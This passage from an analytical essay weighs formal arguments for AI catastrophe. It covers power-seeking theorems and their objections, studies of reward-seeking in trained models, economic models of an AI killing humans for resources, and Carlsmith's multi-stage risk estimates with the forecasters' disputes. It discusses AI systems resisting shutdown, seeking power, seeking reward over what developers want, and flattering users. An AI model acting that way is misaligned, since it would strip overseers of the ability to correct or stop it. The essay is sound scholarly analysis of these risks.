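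3. If it does care about the region, but the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most c to it, every optimal plan still extracts resources when the agent can gain more than c by doing so.

A universe made of bits illustrates this. A 1 is an unspent bit, a 0 is a spent one, and an X is a disordered one. The agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into an X, and it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1 in any region. It values each region at the number of 1s there, multiplied by a weight.

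Suppose the universe has two regions, each with a hundred 1s and a hundred 0s. The agent gives weight 1 to the region where humans live and weight 2 to the other. If the agent does nothing, the universe is worth 100 × 1 + 100 × 2 = 300 at each time step. If it burns all the 1s in the human region and uses the energy to fill the other region with 1s, the universe is worth 200 × 2 = 400. The agent therefore burns the human region, even though it cares somewhat about that region.

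If we swap the weights, the agent burns the other region and fills ours. Thorstad points out that the agent's designers would presumably choose the weights, and that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect a low weight for humans. They do argue that such an agent never leaves the human region alone, whatever the weights. They also argue that it is unlikely to satisfy human preferences, because these are complicated and the agent pushes the universe to an extreme. That may be right, but it is a separate argument about human values that the theorems don't support.

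The theorems establish fairly unsurprising results. An agent that cares nothing for humans will use their resources if doing so takes little effort. An agent that cares somewhat will make trade-offs, but so do governments when they move money from one region to another. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an AI system would make trade-offs so large that humanity permanently loses control, and whether it would depends on how much it cares about us.

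### Keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to say something about agents with almost any goal. Their theorems, published in 2021, concern Markov decision processes, which are the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning (training an agent with rewards). A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each state, and a rule for what happens next that depends only on the present state and the chosen action. A discount rate γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on receives a total of

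R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward.

In a small example, an agent can either enter a shutdown state or go to a junction and from there choose one of three other end states. It stays forever in whichever end state it enters. The rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The example ignores the reward at the junction and the one-step delay, which hardly matter when γ is close to 1. The agent does best by going to the end state with the highest reward. Ties have probability zero, so each end state has a 1/4 chance of being the best. Three of them lie beyond the junction, so going to the junction is optimal three times in four. If 99 end states lay beyond the junction, going there would be optimal 99% of the time.

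Turner and colleagues don't need to assume independent rewards. They start from any assignment of rewards to states, or any probability distribution over such assignments, and consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. Four different rewards can go to four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest reward lies beyond the junction. In general, suppose two actions lead to separate sets of futures, and the first set contains a copy of the second once we relabel some states. Turner and colleagues prove that at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second, whatever the discount rate.

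They also define the power of a state, which is roughly how well an agent can expect to do from there if it acts optimally, averaged over the rewards it might have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward under an optimal policy, and E is the average over possible rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the rewards in the example are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the junction's power is the expected value of the highest of three rewards, 0.75, and the shutdown state's power is the expected value of a single reward, 0.5. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power under most shuffles.

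They conclude, in a passage Thorstad quotes, that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents. This conjecture is much closer to what an argument for catastrophe needs, but they did not prove it.

### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

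Thorstad raises five challenges to theorems of this kind. The most basic is "premise shifting", which means proving something other than what the argument needs. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people couldn't simply switch off an AI system that was trying to take over, but it doesn't show that any system would try. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also usually do better by staying on, and it would have more power, in the technical sense, whenever it was better placed to save them. Defenders can reply that the theorems were meant to supply only one step. An agent that resists shutdown is in conflict with whoever wants to shut it down, and more resources would help it win. This makes some conflict plausible, but how far the agent would go depends on what else it values.

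Another challenge is "designer neutrality". Turner and colleagues assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, but those people will choose its rewards with some care. Suppose that in the small example the designers set the reward for shutdown at 0.9, while the other three rewards are still random numbers between 0 and 1. Going to the junction is then optimal only if at least one of the three is above 0.9, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

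However, with 99 end states beyond the junction, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 − 0.9⁹⁹, or more than 99.99%. When an agent has many other options, the designers would have to make shutdown more attractive than practically all of them. An agent with that preference might switch itself off, which is close to the problem MIRI researchers failed to solve when they tried to specify an agent that neither resists shutdown nor causes it. Still, the 99.99% figure is too pessimistic, because it assumes that designers control the reward for shutdown but have no influence on any of the other rewards.

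In a later version of the critique, Thorstad asks why shuffled rewards matter. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down. Most ways of shuffling those values would make it prefer something else, but the agent acts on the values it has. The natural reason to care is that the shuffles represent our ignorance about which values training will produce. That ignorance justifies treating all shuffles alike only if we know nothing that favours some of them, and developers usually know a fair amount about what they rewarded.

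One of Thorstad's challenges concerns "threat durability", which is whether a danger would survive an easy fix. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has nine of the twelve end states in the small example, the agent goes there 75% of the time. By the reasoning of Turner and colleagues, we could then make most agents safe by telling them about a big enough Dreamland.

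A defender will say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer but notes that if nine ways of counting sheep amount to one option, we also have to ask which of the states outside Dreamland really differ from the agent's point of view. We can't answer that without knowing something about the agent's goals, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed not to require such knowledge. This objection seems to me the hardest to answer, because it applies to the method of counting and not just to the conclusions people draw from it.

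The other two challenges are about the agent's mind. According to the "wise fool" objection, the models describe an agent that is wise enough to defeat humanity but simple enough to fit a basic form of reinforcement learning, which psychologists consider a badly incomplete account of human thought. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated in 2022 that training advanced agents under most reward settings would still give them internal goals that lead them to seek power. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond what they had proved.

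The last challenge, "amorality", is that the models leave out moral understanding and motivation. Someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the correct moral values among these options would rank one of the three bad ones highest, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her. Defenders can accept this and say that the theorems describe agents whose values nobody has managed to shape. The disagreement is then about how hard it is to give an AI system decent values, which the theorems don't address.

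### Power in general decision problems

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has studied what follows if we assume very little about an agent's goals. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds only that such an agent tends to preserve its options, preserve its present goals, and leave less of the future to chance. A tendency to preserve options need not lead to a takeover. Disempowering humans could even close off options by leaving the agent with fewer other agents to interact with.

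In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney partially defends the claim that power is useful for most goals. The paper replaces Markov decision processes with decision trees, which branch whenever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, and end in final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. A "random agent" maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and gives zero probability to complete indifference.

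In the simplest sense, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, because the agent can never do worse there, and for some goals the extra lottery is better than all the others. In a more demanding sense, a position gives more power if it extends the available lotteries in every direction, as extra money might. A random agent chooses such a position with probability 1, because whatever it wants, it can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

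Gallow had objected that defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost makes it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney grants that the proofs are elementary but draws the further consequence that agents will take risks to gain power. Suppose an agent values a weak position at 0.5, a strong one at 0.6, and failure at 0. To reach the strong position, it will accept any probability of failure p for which (1 − p) × 0.6 is greater than 0.5, which means any risk below about 17%.

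With some idealisation, the results also cover several familiar cases. Survival never reduces the set of lotteries available to an agent, because a living agent can choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do. Free information never reduces the set either, because the agent can ignore it.

Real choices usually involve trade-offs, however. A company that spends its cash on a factory can't spend the same cash on research, so neither choice offers all the lotteries that the other does. Tarsney therefore tries a looser definition, in which one position gives more power if it contains a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and at least one more. But then a random agent may have no tendency to choose power. Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C, and the agent can go up or down:

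| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The first option under "down" is a copy of "up" with A and B swapped, and "down" also has an extra option, so going down gives the agent more power in the looser sense. But C is equally likely under every option, so only the agent's preference between A and B affects its choice. An agent that prefers A goes up, one that prefers B goes down, and a random agent is equally likely to prefer either. The extra option is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

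Tarsney then proves that no convergent instrumental goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face. For many choices, we can't predict what an agent will do just from its wanting power unless we also know what it wants power for. Tarsney thinks the predictions are better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In the extreme case, an agent that could bring about any outcome would have every possible lottery available, so no other position could offer it more.

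This is the situation that people worried about a takeover have in mind, so the result helps their case. But it applies only once an AI system has a real chance of near-absolute power, and the outcomes in the tree can include how the agent got there. An agent that strongly valued human self-government would assign low utility to any outcome in which it had seized control. Random agents would seldom have that goal, but developers will be trying to produce it. Tarsney claims only to have partly vindicated one premise of the argument for catastrophe, and says it is unclear whether power-seeking tendencies will be hard to remove reliably.

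### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems are not optimal, and nobody picks their goals at random. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to bring the theorems closer to practice by considering only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent with such a goal would probably still avoid shutdown in a new situation. The result partly answers the objection about designers, but it still assumes that training gives the agent a definite goal and that we can treat the remaining goals alike.

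More recent work starts from the training process and mostly concerns reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines this as actively reasoning about what would lead to high reward and acting accordingly. It differs from reward hacking, which is getting a high reward by doing something the designers didn't intend. A simple agent that drives a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A model that reports its test results honestly only because a grader might notice faked ones is seeking reward without hacking it.

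Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for studying why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and how much each training pressure contributes. Apollo is an AI safety organisation, and the other authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The team tests the framework on real training runs. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

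A simple count shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 training episodes. If they all involve the same kind of task, a skill specific to that task and the habit of asking what the grader wants each get 1,000 rounds of practice. If they cover 100 kinds of task equally, each specific skill gets only 10 rounds, but the habit still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL* has a toy model with the same tendency. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, it can dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

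A reader of *Physics of RL* reasonably objected that arithmetic also works across many environments and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour general skills of every kind, including the ones developers want, so the models don't show that reward-seeking will dominate. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which traits already common before reinforcement learning have an advantage. If this holds for large models, developers could influence the outcome by shaping a model's character early.

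The experimental evidence is mixed so far. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both results could be correct if the effect depends on the amount or variety of training, but this is a guess.

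This work narrows the gap between optimal agents and trained ones. Researchers can measure how often a trait occurs instead of counting shuffled rewards, and the models now include designers' choices, such as the mix of tasks, as factors that affect the result. But showing that a system seeks reward does not show that it would seek power over humanity. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so different copies generally don't share a goal, and that modest rewards would satisfy many such systems. It describes them as notably safer than an AI system that needs to control the whole world's resources, but warns of an enormous risk of losing control if they become wildly superhuman. That warning depends on further arguments about what a superhuman reward-seeker would do, which the models of training don't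 provide.

### Two economic models

In 2024, one writer answered Cowen by adding a superintelligent AI to a textbook model of trade. In the original model, each consumer starts with some goods and chooses the best bundle they can afford at market prices. An equilibrium is a set of prices and bundles at which everybody does this and demand equals supply. In the new version, consumer 1 is the AI system, and before trading begins it can kill all the other consumers and take their goods. Let k be 1 if it does this and 0 if it doesn't. If pⱼ is the price of good j, eᵢⱼ is the amount that consumer i starts with, and x₁ⱼ is the amount that the AI system ends up with, its budget is

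Σⱼ pⱼx₁ⱼ = (1 − k) Σⱼ pⱼe₁ⱼ + k Σᵢ Σⱼ pⱼeᵢⱼ

There is always an equilibrium in which the AI system kills everyone, and no other equilibrium gives it a higher utility. The proof is that after killing everyone, the system owns all the goods in the economy. It could not have ended up with more of anything by trading peacefully, and it always prefers having more.

The writer admitted that adding the option to kill feels almost like cheating, but argued that agents in most economic models trade peacefully only because the models give them no other choice. The exercise was meant to make critics say which assumption they reject. They could reject the assumption that the AI system cares only about its own consumption, which builds in indifference to humans, or the assumption that killing everyone takes no resources and always succeeds. One reader objected that the economy has no production, so the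 AI system loses nothing when the people who could have made things for it are dead.

Changing the second assumption alone changes the result. Suppose the economy contains 100 units of goods, and peaceful trade would be worth as much to the AI system as having 30 of them. If an attack wins all 100 units with probability q and otherwise leaves the system with nothing, its expected payoff is 100q, so attacking is better than trading only if q is above 30%. Economists often expect other AI systems to keep a dangerous one in check, which would lower q. The writer thought that AI systems that each wanted to kill us would cooperate and divide the spoils. The model contains only one AI system, so it can't be used to decide between these views. It is explicit, as Cowen asked, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

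*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, uses the value of a statistical life, a figure based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Governments often use it to put a price on safety. At a value of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the country in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. In his model, the best level of spending also depends on how far money can reduce the risk. He concludes that spending at least 1% of national output every year can be justified, even if we place no value on future generations.

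The size of the risk is an input to this calculation. If the risk is one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the same formula gives $10 per person instead of $100,000. Jones's model can therefore show that a fairly small risk would justify a lot of spending, if the spending works. But it gives no evidence that the risk is 1%, so it isn't the demonstration Cowen wanted.

### Is it too early for a model?

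One objection to Cowen's request is that any model built now would give false precision. It would have so many adjustable assumptions that its author could get almost any answer, and readers might trust that answer too much because it came from equations. This is a real danger when a model produces a single number, but less of a problem when the author varies the assumptions and reports what changes, as with the chance of a successful attack in the trade model. Verbal arguments also have adjustable assumptions, and they are harder to see.

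Another reply compares Cowen's request to asking somebody ten million years ago for a model of what would happen to the ground sloths. Most kinds of ground sloth died out in the millennia after humans arrived in the Americas, probably in part because of hunting. Ten million years ago there were no humans, so nobody could have estimated how many sloths humans would kill. Researchers have since simulated how hunters could have wiped out large animals, but they had evidence about when the hunters arrived and how fast such animals breed.

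The comparison is a good answer to anyone who infers from the lack of a calibrated model that there is no danger. It is much less helpful to someone who is confident of a catastrophe. An observer ten million years ago who knew too little to build a model would also have known too little to be 90% sure that a new species would wipe out the sloths.

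## Probability estimates built by multiplying stages

The theorems and economic models do not establish how likely a catastrophe is. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, tried to estimate this. He divided one route to catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six numbers to get about 5% by 2070. Others have since assigned their own probabilities to the same premises; some reached totals far below 1%, and one reached 69%. People have also long disputed whether multiplying stages is a good way to estimate such a risk.

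### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. And that model is accurate enough for them to see what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". His premises, somewhat shortened, are that by 2070:

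1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
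5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity (40%).
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Stopping after the fourth premise gives 13.5%. So Carlsmith thought there was roughly a one in seven chance that misaligned AI would do a trillion dollars of damage, and that a little under two-fifths of those cases would end in catastrophe.

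In the report, Carlsmith didn't argue for the 65%. He based it on other forecasts of AI progress and invited readers to substitute their own number. He had some doubt about the incentives because collections of specialised systems might do the same work without any of them planning strategically.

He expected it to be very difficult to build a system with completely safe goals. But developers can limit what a system is able to do and which situations it encounters, so a system with imperfect goals might never seek power. He also expected testing to expose many dangerous systems, unless they deceived their testers.

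He thought smaller failures would probably come first and give people some warning, and that companies would have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. But he was pessimistic about international coordination and expected careless developers to put pressure on careful ones. A trillion dollars in damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, is still very far from the end of human control, so he gave the step to disempowerment only 40%.

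Carlsmith was not confident in any of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also had two doubts about the exercise. The story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and forecasts of that type are usually wrong. He had also discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues, most of whom were already worried about AI.

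These figures are from 2021. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10%, but gave no new numbers for the separate premises. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, and wrote at the time that he was "substantially more worried" about misalignment than the median view there. We can't infer from that comparison what probability he would now give.

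His first two premises have also become easier to accept, since companies now compete openly to build AI agents that plan and act. Setting both to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged raises the product to about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt is then about alignment and whether people could contain a system that had gone wrong.

### What the reviewers and superforecasters thought

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and give their own probabilities, and Carlsmith collected their responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The reviewers included the forecaster Eli Lifland and Nate Soares of MIRI, who set out his disagreements in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

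Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with a strong measured record in forecasting tournaments. They first worked alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge each other, and where some other superforecasters joined in, and held a final round in May 2023. For each question, the aggregate is the median of everyone's last forecast. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compared the results with his own:

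| | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 90% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% | 80% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 69% |

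Soares chose his numbers quickly and to the nearest 5%, so his 100% means something like "nearly certain".

The superforecasters' estimates for Carlsmith's first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%, but their estimates for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his figure of about 25%. They thought it quite likely that people would have the means and the motive to build these systems and would find them hard to align, but they didn't expect this to end in disaster. Even after misaligned systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, the superforecasters saw a 5% chance of disempowerment and a 95% chance that humans would keep some control.

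Soares and Carlsmith debated this step. Soares thought that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone, so a disaster that served as a warning was unlikely. He also thought people would fail to act on such a warning. COVID-19 did about ten trillion dollars of damage, and he saw no sign that governments would stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters and still turned many people against nuclear power. If an AI system killed 50 million people and the world barely got it under control, he would expect research bans and intense international coordination. He had some sympathy for Soares's point about the narrow range of capabilities, and said it had made him think about raising his 40% estimate.

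Much of the disagreement between a superforecaster and Soares is in these two rows of the table. Dividing the estimate into stages helps readers locate such disagreements, which is useful even if nobody trusts the totals.

The superforecasters' 40% for the last premise is odd for a different reason, since it implies that permanently disempowering humanity would more likely than not fall short of an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks this is largely a philosophical question, on which he has less reason to defer to forecasters. Someone could reject the premise because they expect AI systems to create a good future without us, or because they define existential catastrophe more strictly. Using Carlsmith's 95% instead would raise the product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

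He moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates, because their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much and their record on questions about the distant future is less proven. But he admitted that he would have become more worried if they had given higher numbers than his, so it would be inconsistent to ignore lower ones.

### Why 0.2% and 1% can both be right

The superforecasters also gave a probability for all six premises being true together. Their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. It is tempting to conclude that dividing the question into stages made them underestimate the risk by a factor of five. That doesn't follow, because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three people judge two premises, each giving the second one a probability on the assumption that the first is true:

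| | First premise | Second premise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Cal | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 9% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 4%, but the median of the three people's own products is 9%. The figures differ, even though nobody made a mistake, because Ann and Ben each doubt a different premise, and taking the median for each premise makes the typical person look doubtful about both. The product of the medians can also be the higher figure. If Cal had given each premise 60%, it would be 36%, while the median of the products would still be 9%.

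Testing whether the stages biased the superforecasters requires comparing each forecaster's product with the same person's direct estimate. In its survey, Good Judgment explained the worry that many premises push the answer down, and asked forecasters whether their direct estimates differed much from their products, and in which direction. Carlsmith's summary doesn't tally the answers, so the fivefold gap remains weak evidence of bias.

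Other answers suggest that wording matters at least as much. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. The two numbers are compatible because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference could justify so large a gap. One forecaster gave two sets of numbers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith had to average the two sets.

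### The multiple-stage fallacy

The survey question referred to the multiple-stage fallacy, an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky had named several years earlier. People commit it when they reach too low a probability by listing many stages and giving each a middling probability that doesn't properly account for the earlier stages having been passed. Yudkowsky took his main example from Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president, and gave each a probability of 50%. Multiplying these gives 1/64, or about 2%.

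When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that Trump would get through the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

Yudkowsky thinks three errors usually contribute to the fallacy. The most important is weak conditioning. The probability of a later stage should be what we would believe after actually seeing the earlier stages happen, and most people don't change their minds enough when they only imagine it. Suppose (these numbers are invented) there was a 25% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would get through each stage with a probability of 95%, and a 75% chance that he was a weak one, who would get through each with a probability of 35%. His chance at the first stage is then

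0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.50

which agrees with Silver. But each success is evidence that he is strong. After one success the chance of another is 64%, and after four it is 92%. The probability of getting through all six stages is

0.25 × 0.95⁶ + 0.75 × 0.35⁶ ≈ 0.185

or nearly 19%, about twelve times what six halves give. Somebody could agree with Silver about the first stage, and about what kinds of candidate Trump might be, and still arrive at the wrong total by using 50% every time.

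Another error is to ignore routes to the outcome that skip one of the listed stages, because the product then covers only some of the ways to reach it. Yudkowsky doesn't think this error mattered much in Silver's case. It applies to Carlsmith's premises because somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith had allowed for such cases, but doubted that they made up more than half of the risk. If he was right, including them would at most double his estimate, to about 10%.

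The remaining error is a preference for middling numbers. People who have read about overconfidence are reluctant to say 95%, so anyone can make an event look improbable by adding stages. Soares's rule of thumb is that if we try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages, the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the form of the argument.

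Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by also giving a version with three premises. It combined the difficulty of alignment with the pull towards deploying unsafe systems, and put everything that follows deployment into one premise. With probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, it again came to about 5%. The agreement is a weak check, because he had chosen the numbers to be consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. Soares's own numbers illustrate the problem better. Although he was on guard against the fallacy, his total was 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

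It is harder to say how common the fallacy is. If an event forecast at 2% happens, that is weak evidence against the forecasting method, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout and had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of people using the approach, and whether it helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

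A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought Kaufman had probably still made the conditioning error. His numbers implied a chance of only about 3% that a company would freeze somebody properly and keep them frozen. If that did happen, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also make most of the later obstacles less likely, such as nobody ever developing the technology for revival. Working this out for some thirty obstacles is daunting, though it is easier for an argument with six premises.

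### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

The same dispute returned in 2025, after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated the risk from misaligned AI by listing five ways in which humanity might escape:

| Way of escaping | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
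| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 30% |
| People see a near miss and shut them down | 60% | 40% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6%. The structure is close to that of the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues. Bentham's Bulldog didn't find the number reassuring. He thought it meant that a reader was much likelier to die because of a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident.

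Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (Harms, 2025). Bentham's Bulldog had already answered this charge by saying that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier escapes had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He argued that his stages were unlike Silver's, because Trump would probably get through the remaining stages once he had got through three, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might still fail to kill everybody.

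Harms thought that saying "I am conditioning" was not enough, and objected in particular to Bentham's Bulldog's wish to take "the outside view on each step". An outside view starts from how similar cases usually turn out and ignores the details of this one. Harms gave the example of a list of stages in which humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. A person asked about 2093 might say that they know little about that year but that 99% sounds reasonable. Multiplying a hundred such answers gives a survival probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and so a 63% chance of doom.

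In this example, modest judgements about each year lead to an extreme view of the century. Multiplying stages can raise an estimate of doom as easily as lower it. Underconfident answers make catastrophe look unlikely when the stages are things that must go wrong, and make survival look unlikely when they are things that must go right.

The 99% also isn't properly conditioned on having survived the earlier years. People who have survived superintelligence until 2093 have probably learned how to live with it, so the risk in that year should be much lower than in the first. If the risk were 5% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total over the century would be just under 10%. That is much lower than the total in Harms's example, even though the first-year risk is five times as high.

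The table of escapes could have a similar problem. If ordinary training fails to make AI systems safe, that is evidence that alignment is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, and perhaps that companies are careless. Better methods and a timely shutdown would then both be less likely to work. Lowering their probabilities from 70% and 60% to 40% each would triple the total, from 2.6% to 7.8%. He may have already allowed for this when he chose 70% and 60%, but a reader can't tell from the numbers alone.

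Harms also pressed him on what the stages meant. "Nobody builds them" covered the entire future up to a very distant date, and included a worldwide ban. Harms objected that the book recommends a ban, so counting on one is a strange reason to disagree with a book about what happens if nobody stops. Removing this stage changes the estimate little, since dividing by 0.9 gives a 2.9% risk if somebody does build superintelligence. The objection matters more for deciding what to do, because a government that relaxed because it expected a ban would make the ban less likely.

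"Ordinary training" was also ambiguous. Bentham's Bulldog had named reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Harms argued that other techniques were already replacing it. A reader then suggested that Bentham's Bulldog had used the term as shorthand for present-day alignment methods in general, which he confirmed when Harms asked. But this broader meaning makes it less clear where ordinary training stops and better methods begin, which matters because the estimate assigns a separate 70% to each.

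Harms listed several alternative routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out. People could use an obedient superintelligence to do something terrible. A single power-hungry system could hold humanity hostage with a biological weapon even if nearly all other systems were aligned. People could also lose influence gradually as AI systems outcompeted them. Bentham's Bulldog had given human misuse a separate probability of 8%, which brought his total for catastrophes involving AI to around 10%, but he hadn't included the other routes.

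Bentham's Bulldog gave ordinary training a 70% chance partly because existing models seem friendly. As counterexamples, Harms cited GPT-4o, which flattered its users because it was trained on their approval, and xAI's Grok, which behaved antisocially. Bentham's Bulldog conceded in conversation that the models had been harmless mainly because they "weren't agentic", meaning that they did little on their own. If so, their record is weaker evidence about the agents that companies are building now, and the 70% estimate has less support. Harms didn't offer an alternative total, and dislikes summing up people's views in a single probability of doom.

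### Asking what survival requires

An outcome is conjunctive if it needs every one of several things to happen, and disjunctive if it needs only one of them. Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog both treat catastrophe as conjunctive and survival as disjunctive. Soares suspected that this choice, more than any evidence, was keeping the estimates low, and offered a list going the other way. For humanity to reach 2070 alive, he suggested, we need all of the following:

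1. We have at least 20 years to prepare (50%).
2. The technical problem of alignment turns out to be pretty easy (75%).
3. The research community takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%).

The product is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance that humanity doesn't survive. Soares said these weren't his own numbers, only the sort that a person trying to be sensibly uncertain might choose. The same person could go through Carlsmith's six premises in the same way and get 5% instead. The two answers can't both be right, and Soares thinks the way to correct for the fallacy is to write out both lists and try to reconcile them.

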